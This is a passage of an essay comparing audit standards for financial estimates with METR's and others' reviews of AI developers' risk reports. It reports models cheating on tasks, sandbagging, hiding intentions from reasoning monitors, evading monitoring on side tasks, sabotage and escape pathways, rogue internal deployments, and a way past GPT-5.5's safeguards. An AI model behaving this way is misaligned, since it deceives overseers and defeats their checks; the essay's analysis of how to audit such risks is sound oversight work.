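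The two standards can also lead to different amounts. Suppose a company expects to pay between $10 million and $50 million on a large batch of customer claims, and no figure in that range is more likely than any other. It would record $10 million under ASC 450, which uses the bottom of the range in such cases, and $30 million under IAS 37, which uses the middle. Auditors could approve either figure, depending on which standard applies. They judge whether an estimate is reasonable under a particular set of rules, and no one has written such rules for estimates of AI risk.

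Using the accounting categories wouldn't solve this problem, because they don't take into account how large a remote loss would be. The developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is clearly remote, and even the top of the auditor's range, 4 in 100, probably is too. If the attack would do $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss at the top of the range is $40 billion a year, but the company could still leave it out of its accounts. Both standards also cover only conditions or obligations that already exist, which usually excludes an attack that nobody has started. Leaving out unlikely disasters makes sense in accounts written for investors, but these rules would be a poor model for a safety regulator, who wants to know about those disasters.

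Lawyers have much more experience than AI developers with auditors' requests for probabilities, and they mostly decline to give them. In the United States, an auditor has the client ask its lawyers for a letter about any lawsuits. Under a 1975 American Bar Association policy, lawyers should normally predict the outcome only when a loss is "probable" or "remote," both of which the policy defines narrowly. So in most cases the auditor gets a description of the dispute but no forecast.

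Lawyers have good reasons not to give auditors a frank assessment of a case. Once shared, the assessment may lose its legal protection as confidential, and the other side could then demand to see it. A letter that gives the client a 70% chance of losing would greatly help the other side in settlement talks. The outcome may also depend on a judge the lawyers have never met and evidence they haven't read yet.

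AI developers have similar reasons to be vague. If a safety team wrote that its model had a 1 in 100 chance of helping to kill thousands of people and an attack followed, the victims' lawyers would quote that estimate. A law that requires developers to estimate such risks may need to limit how others can use the estimates in court, or developers will word them vaguely too.

For an American auditor, a lawyer's refusal to supply information is serious enough to rule out a clean opinion. If the lawyer honestly can't predict the outcome, the auditor treats that as part of the evidence that the matter is uncertain. AI auditors could usefully make the same distinction, treating it as a limit on the audit when a developer withholds its red-team results, but not when it shares everything and admits that it can't estimate the last factor.

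### What an auditor can say about a forecast

The closest standard for the developer's estimate is ISAE 3400, which covers financial forecasts and is reprinted in the IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 2* (2021). The auditor gives an opinion that the company prepared the forecast properly. The auditor also states, in the negative form used for limited assurance, that nothing suggests the assumptions fail to provide a reasonable basis for the forecast.

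The wording for the assumptions is weaker because the evidence for them is itself about the future and therefore speculative. The IAASB does allow a positive opinion on the assumptions if the auditor is satisfied enough. Australia's AUASB is stricter and permits only limited assurance on a forecast's assumptions.

ISAE 3400 also distinguishes a forecast, whose assumptions are management's best estimates, from a projection, which includes hypothetical assumptions. A projection might show what a new factory would earn if it sold everything it made. The auditor doesn't need evidence for a hypothetical assumption, but must be satisfied that it suits the projection's purpose and isn't clearly unrealistic.

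An AI developer could avoid having to support its weakest figure by presenting it as a hypothesis. It could publish the risk "assuming that one in a thousand attackers completes the attack", and an auditor could approve the document without any evidence for that rate. The IAASB requires the report on a projection to identify the hypothetical assumptions and warn against using the projection for other purposes, but a journalist or customer may repeat the headline figure without the warning.

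A forecast also shouldn't extend beyond the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. The IAASB suggests that this period could be short for a company introducing a new product. A developer that releases a more capable model every few months may have no reasonable basis for forecasting a whole year.

In the example, the auditor would begin by asking the developer to replace its single figure with a range and explain which assumptions matter most. If it agreed, the report might read:

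"Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the four ranges lack a reasonable basis. In our opinion, the developer calculated the combined range correctly from them. That range includes risks well above 1 in 10,000 a year, so our work does not support a claim that the risk is within the limit. The true risk may be outside the range."

If the developer insisted on publishing only the figure of 1 in 100,000, the auditor could not issue a clean report. The IAASB gives the example of a company that doesn't adequately disclose the consequences of highly sensitive assumptions, and requires the auditor to qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or withdraw. If a significant assumption has no reasonable basis, the auditor must give an adverse opinion or withdraw.

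A developer might copy the auditor's ranges into its own report for convenience. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 301*, an American standard on forecasts, only the party responsible for a forecast can take responsibility for the assumptions, because the forecast depends on that party's plans and actions. The developer should therefore have its own reasons for believing the ranges, because otherwise the auditor ends up giving an opinion on its own work.

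### How well auditors do this in practice

Auditors have had these procedures for many years, but the evidence on how they use them is not very encouraging. That evidence comes from financial audits, where most estimates are easier to test than an AI developer's.

Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined estimates reported by public companies and found that those based on management's own models and subjective inputs could be uncertain by many times the auditor's threshold for a material error. This uncertainty carried over into profits and earnings per share. They suggested that regulators and standard setters might be asking for assurance that nobody could provide on the most uncertain estimates. They didn't conclude that audits were worthless, or that auditors lacked the skill to use modern valuation methods.

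The developer's estimate has the same problem to a greater degree. The worst combination in the auditor's range gives a risk 400 times the tolerable level, so even a perfect audit would leave far too much uncertainty for the decision.

A second problem is how auditors choose to test estimates. *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) draws on interviews with 24 very experienced auditors. Most chose to verify management's estimate piece by piece, even though the rules allowed them to make their own, and they relied too heavily on management's process. Reported problems included failing to notice that an estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with external conditions, and leaving specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

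Griffith and colleagues blame the standards and the firms rather than laziness. They think that the standards and the firms' own policies both emphasised verifying management's model, and that firms divided knowledge between auditors and specialists so that neither saw the whole estimate. Auditors had carried over a method that works for accounts with little uncertainty, where they can check invoices. Regulators' inspections reinforced the habit.

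Twenty-four interviews can't show how common the problem is across the profession, but an auditor could easily make the mistake they describe with the developer's estimate. An auditor working piece by piece would match the 50 attempts to the banned accounts, count the 300 red-team attacks, read the survey and file the consultant's letter, and every item would check out. The auditor would still miss the stolen weights, the skilled attackers and the fact that all four figures lean the same way, because none of these problems is visible in any single item.

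*The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (Griffin, 2010) reports an experiment that varied how subjective an estimate's inputs were and how imprecise its outcome was. Auditors were most likely to demand a change when both subjectivity and imprecision were high. They seem to recognise a very uncertain estimate, at least when a researcher presents one, so their difficulty may come more from the routine of a real audit than from their judgment.

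Regulators have tried to change how auditors test estimates. According to Compliance Week, PCAOB inspectors often criticized auditors' work on estimates, which prompted the board to write AS 2501. The PCAOB adopted the standard in December 2018. The IAASB revised its own standard the same year, hoping to encourage what it calls a more independent and challenging mindset. An international group of audit regulators linked 29% of audit problems to estimates, the Journal of Accountancy (2019) reported.

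That figure dates from before the new rules took effect, so it can't show whether they worked. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), written by its staff mainly for auditors of smaller companies, goes over the three procedures again and describes estimates as often among the riskiest areas of an audit. It warns that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it, which is close to what the interviews found a decade earlier. This suggests that the old habits remain a concern, but it doesn't show how many audits go wrong. The IAASB is still collecting opinions on its revised standard through a public survey it issued in February 2026.

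Better rules may also do little to solve this problem. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* predicted that the PCAOB's changes would make little difference. The changes don't require auditors to learn valuation or make specialists more responsible for the outcome, and they can't reduce the uncertainty in the estimates. Putting biologists and security experts in charge of AI audits, instead of calling them in to advise, could fix the first two problems but not the uncertainty.

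### Publishing the range or refusing an opinion

When auditors can't make an uncertain estimate precise, they can still insist that the company disclose how uncertain it is. The *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) proposes that companies disclose how accurate their past estimates were and how uncertain their current ones are. It also proposes changes to audits and to what auditors tell readers. The IAASB already requires auditors to gather evidence about a company's disclosures on estimation uncertainty.

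This approach suits AI well. A developer could publish the ranges for its four factors, show which factors matter most, and list its earlier predictions beside what happened. The auditor could then give a useful opinion on whether this account was complete and unbiased, without knowing the true risk. The IAASB's rules on forecasts would also help, because they require the company to explain how it chose the ends of a range and forbid it from choosing them misleadingly.

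An official who has to allow a release or block it can still apply a rule to a range as wide as 9 in a million to 2.6 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the example passes when the rule uses the developer's best estimate and narrowly fails when it uses the middle of the auditor's range. It fails by a factor of 7 if the rule uses the average, and by a factor of 26 if it uses the top of the range. The evidence is the same each time, so the result depends on how much doubt the government is willing to accept. An auditor who reports only a pass or a fail makes that political choice for everyone without saying so.

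Stricter rules would also block some safe models whose developers can't prove they are safe. But they would give developers a reason to pay for better evidence, whereas a rule based on the developer's own estimate rewards optimistic estimates.

The auditor's other option is to refuse to give an opinion. The IAASB requires an auditor of a forecast to disclaim the opinion or withdraw if circumstances prevent a necessary procedure. Wide uncertainty alone isn't a reason to do either. In the example, the auditor had evidence for each range, and reporting that the risk might be well above the limit is far more informative than giving no opinion.

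An auditor who can't support any range for an estimate should decline to give an opinion. That could easily happen with the last factor, since very few people have ever attempted a biological attack on this scale, and none had the help of a modern AI model. The auditor might decide that the range of 0.0003 to 0.01 was only a guess, and report on the attempts and safeguards but not on the overall risk. The developer should then not be allowed to call its 1 in 100,000 estimate audited.

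If an auditor disclaims an opinion on an American listed company's accounts, the company generally can't use them to meet its reporting obligations, so it has a strong reason to find the missing evidence. But an AI developer that has only made a voluntary promise, as under the White House Accord, could receive a disclaimer and release its model anyway.

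## What outside reviewers found when they tested developers' risk estimates

Real frontier developers mostly describe risk in words, unlike the invented developer with four factors, which gave its auditor a number to test. In its first risk report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A reader can't tell whether this means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and two employees who agreed on the wording might have disagreed about the odds by that much.

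Such grades are more useful for showing change. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is about the company's 186-page report, describes two grades that got worse. Anthropic raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also worsened its grade for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months.

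Developers rarely give numbers, and those they give are rough. Anthropic estimated in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months, but it requires outside review only "in certain circumstances", as the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out. A trust with some oversight of the company could have asked for a review of the August report, but it had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

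### Numbers that an auditor could take apart

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each of the most serious risks. The estimate may be a number, a score or a description such as "low".

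Signatories also agree to let independent outsiders evaluate their models. The code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searched properly but found nobody qualified. The outsiders' task is to test the model, though, and the code doesn't clearly require them to check the developer's risk estimate.

A few researchers have started to build numerical risk models that an auditor could examine piece by piece. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has worked mostly on cyberattacks. Its researchers divide an attack into steps and begin with the rate at which attackers succeed at each step without AI. They then ask experts how much an AI model would change those rates, and show them hacking problems the model can solve as concrete evidence. The experts can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. A computer then draws thousands of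 combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

The spread can be very wide, as it was for the invented developer's four factors. If an attack has six steps and the experts could be wrong about each by a factor of three, the combined estimate could be about 15 times too high or too low, even if the errors are independent. The experts also have to guess how success on a hacking exercise translates into success against a real company, and they may all guess wrong in the same direction. But an auditor can at least see which step matters most and put the same question to a second panel, which isn't possible when the estimate is only "very low".

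### Sixteen staff answers

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the fullest public test of a risk estimate given in words rather than numbers. Anthropic had argued in February that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe through automated R&D. Such a catastrophe could happen if AI took over researchers' work and advanced a dangerous field of science, or AI itself, faster than anyone could manage.

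The argument had three steps. First, Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not automate AI research. Second, AI research is the field Anthropic understands best and uses as an early proxy for other fields, so the model could not automate those either. Third, a model that can't automate research in any important field poses very little risk of this kind.

Anthropic would normally have supported the first step with tests, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer showed its limits. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

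If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 30%, they would all have ticked the lowest box. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody thought the model would reach the threshold, even though a 30% chance is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Only 11 of the 16 people ticked that box at first. Three said that a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five people directly to clarify what they meant. It then reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

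One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and that it had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. The error had already misled METR two months earlier, when *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) stated that all five changed their answers. METR learned otherwise only after receiving more detail about the follow-up.

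The miscount probably matters less than how Anthropic chose whom to question again. It went back only to the people who gave alarming answers, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. People may also feel more pressure in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the respondents hard.

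The survey form may have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from its title and opening that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the company's next danger level for AI research. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems, and the small number of respondents, to be minor.

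More seriously, staff may not be able to judge such things at all. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. That error would lead people to overrate a model, whereas the wording of Anthropic's survey would lead them to underrate it. The two might partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

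METR also questioned the rest of the argument. Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because an AI that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction of research could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic gave no explicit argument for why trouble would show up in AI research before it showed up in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably true but lacked the expertise to investigate it. METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether the model's inability to automate research was enough to call the risk low.

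Nevertheless, METR agreed with the final conclusion that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6. The model had also been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic privately shared further information that helped, such as examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed the outside evidence. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone.

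Similarly, a company can reach a reasonable financial figure for poor reasons, and its auditor can accept the figure after finding better ones. But the best outside evidence about Opus 4.6 didn't exist when Anthropic released the model in February. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 did not turn out to be dangerous in this way, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had adequate grounds for thinking so at the time. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the company's argument nor METR's review covered.

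METR published two versions of its review. The updated one leaves out the miscounted answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct it, and a smaller complaint that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the improvements. METR (2026) recommended reading the original. Publishing both versions is more open than ordinary financial auditing, where a company usually corrects its errors before publication and investors never hear about them.

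### How METR checked the company's answers

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), is the best account of how a reviewer tests what a company says about itself. It concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would deliberately undermine people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic had considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or escaping from the company's control.

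The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and samples of data from Anthropic's tests. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model to hide relevant abilities, that METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance, and that there was no known reason to distrust the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

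METR had used a similar list for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It estimated that GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. From this and other evidence, it judged the model unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, spreading on its own or sabotaging a developer. The estimate would have been much weaker evidence if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do badly on tests or had withheld a better way of using it. METR could not rule out such things from outside, so its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's assurances.

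These assurances, like the written representations management gives an accountant, can be wrong even when nobody is lying. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

The correction mattered because Anthropic was relying on that reasoning to catch a misbehaving model. If training penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to stop writing about it without learning to stop deceiving. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic on this point. It thought it possible but unlikely that the model had bad intentions that were almost instinctive and so never appeared in its reasoning.

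METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether their accounts matched the company's. This is a good audit procedure, but it produced very little evidence. Anthropic invited staff to volunteer, and METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new models, and it had to assume good faith for many other claims, so a developer determined to mislead the reviewers could probably have done so.

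The review improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's comments listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it called the risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another. METR and Anthropic used the same two terms about the February 2026 report on automated research. Neither has defined the terms, so it is hard to say how much they agree.

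In its March 2026 review, METR considered the same kind of risk from Opus 4.6 and again accepted Anthropic's grade, "very low but not negligible". It raised two major objections. First, it said Anthropic had little evidence of limits on what the model could do on its own, since its case again relied on the survey of 16 staff. Second, it said Anthropic's tests for bad intentions might not be sensitive enough, partly because the model could recognise artificial scenarios.

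There were signs that those tests had missed something. METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more than 10% of the time. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but if Anthropic's assessment had overlooked the cheating, it could have overlooked something worse. METR was "Uncertain" about the company's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment.

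Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but, as an auditor would, slightly more worried about the rest of the report, because the flaws suggested that other experiments might contain errors nobody had caught.

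Anthropic also resolved several of METR's concerns through private messages. For example, METR wanted more information on whether any of the company's training exercises rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of an automated scan and said that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises. Its staff had done a basic review of those exercises and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. The decision seems reasonable, but readers can't check it because they haven't seen the results.

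METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its final conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It used the same kind of evidence two months later in the review of automated research. Both reviews suggest that developers' written arguments were not yet strong enough to be relied on alone before release.

### Assessments that start from the reviewer's question

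In all of these reviews of risk reports, Anthropic chose which danger to assess, made the argument and selected most of the evidence, and METR looked for weaknesses. This is a good way to discover that an argument fails, but a poor way to discover how large the risk is, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and the developer may have left out an important danger. In an independent assessment, the reviewer chooses the question and collects evidence to answer it.

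In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR said it planned to assess whole companies, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a judgment on the industry. Its first attempt was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence around whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they might have a motive to try, and whether the companies' monitoring and security gave them an opportunity.

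Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR also drew on its own tests, published research and a separate exercise in which someone had attacked Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the situation to get considerably worse within months.

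This conclusion is more informative than agreement with a developer's grade because it describes what could happen and how far it could go. The attack on Hugging Face in July, two months after the report came out, gave the conclusion some support. It is debatable whether the attack was a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but it showed that agents at one of the four companies could do a lot without permission before anyone stopped them.

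The report still contains no probability estimate, and much of its evidence came from the companies. METR could test the models itself, but it was far less able to test a company's account of how its monitoring worked day to day. The red-teaming exercise at Anthropic was an exception, and METR hoped to arrange similar ones elsewhere.

METR was unusually frank about its compromises. Any company could leave the project silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR didn't always say when a company had removed something. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. An accountant who left out a material finding for that reason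 would have a serious problem. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment about what was relevant.

A reviewer can avoid these negotiations if the model is freely available. METR's *Featured Research* lists three evaluations with no company involvement, all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and, in one case, Qwen. All the listed work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was done in partnership with the developer. A reviewer working alone is completely free to publish but learns very little about how the company trained the model or what its staff do with it.

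Independent tests also go out of date. In April 2026, after six hours of expert work, the UK's AISI found a way past all of the safeguards against misuse for hacking on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test that version. AISI's result was strong evidence against an estimate that the original safeguards rarely fail, but it couldn't support any particular estimate of how often the released ones fail.

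### An independent range for one of Anthropic's figures

The closest thing yet to an auditor's independent range of estimates appeared in November 2026. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

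Part of the evidence was the growth rate of an index that Anthropic builds from many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

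METR's interval covers only statistical error in the index. An auditor might accept 1.7 because it is well inside that interval, but METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 better reflects the uncertainty.

The staff's own estimates were much less accurate. In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Like the February survey, these polls are a reason to be wary of risk estimates that depend on asking employees.

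METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This shows why a reviewer should see both versions, since a company can give a misleading impression by what it leaves out of the public one. Anthropic's August statement that research was not yet twice as fast could still be true. It was about how much AI was helping, while METR's main estimate is of how fast the models were improving, and METR attributed only about 80% of the speedup to AI. The models also kept improving between August and October.

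The difference could affect a decision, because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. If a doubling counts as dramatic, METR's range includes values above and below the threshold, and whether Anthropic should treat it as crossed depends on how much doubt the company is willing to accept.

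Outsiders can do little to check METR's estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. If acceleration is dangerous, this is a good reason for secrecy, but it applies most strongly to the most important findings, so the public will tend to see the least evidence when the risk is greatest.

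### Control over publication

Companies have had several different kinds of power over what METR publishes about them.

| METR's work | What a company could do before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text, mainly for confidential information | No changes |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Remove sensitive information, or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor issue |
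| Automated-research review, May 2026 | Remove sensitive information, or veto the whole review | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold its own confidential information, or leave silently before approving any | Some supporting details removed |
| Acceleration report, November 2026 | Remove non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

The veto looks like the most serious of these powers. Anthropic held it over a review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and, to its credit, let METR publish anyway. METR was also free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. The veto could still have influenced what METR wrote, because reviewers who know a company can block their work have a reason to choose their words carefully. METR wanted future arrangements to allow redactions but not a veto.

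In practice, the power to redact has kept more from readers. Anyone could read METR's detailed objections to the survey of 16 staff and decide whether they were fair. In November, McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, but readers received those conclusions without most of the reasons. Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private, but the PCAOB can inspect their files, and no equivalent body inspects METR's.

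### What an audit of the same estimates would add

METR has used all three procedures that accountants apply to estimates. It examined how Anthropic reached its grades, produced its own range for the speed of progress, and took account of what happened after release. The first has been the most productive. METR used it to find the answer options that couldn't support "very low", the missing reply and the mistaken assurance about training, and a reviewer could find all of these without knowing the true risk.

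Later events have helped check claims about what a model can do. If Opus 4.6 had been able to replace researchers across a whole field, somebody would probably have noticed within a few months. A few months without a catastrophe are little evidence about the risk of a rare one, but the gap later found in Anthropic's filters showed that an assumption behind an earlier grade was wrong.

The reviews fall furthest short on the independent range. METR has published one for the pace of improvement, but none of these reviews gives a range for the chance of a catastrophe. METR agreed with the developer's "very low", but neither defined the term. An auditor would first ask the developer what "very low" means, perhaps less than one chance in 100,000 a year, and could then agree or disagree with that figure. METR might well have been unable to support such a figure, which would also have been useful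 to know.

An auditor would also want more corroboration of the company's claims. One interview with a volunteer is a limited check on a long list of assurances, particularly after one of them turned out to be doubtful. The reviewers could choose which employees to interview and ask for the original survey forms and follow-up messages instead of summaries. With the forms, METR would have found the missing answer in March.

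Developers could make the next review easier by writing down predictions that could be proved wrong. METR recommended this in 2025, and in March 2026 it complained that Anthropic had made few such predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic might have predicted, for instance, that the model would fail at least nine out of ten research projects that take a new employee a week. A reviewer could have checked that within a month, and a developer that got several such predictions wrong would have had a harder time persuading anyone that the risk was very low.
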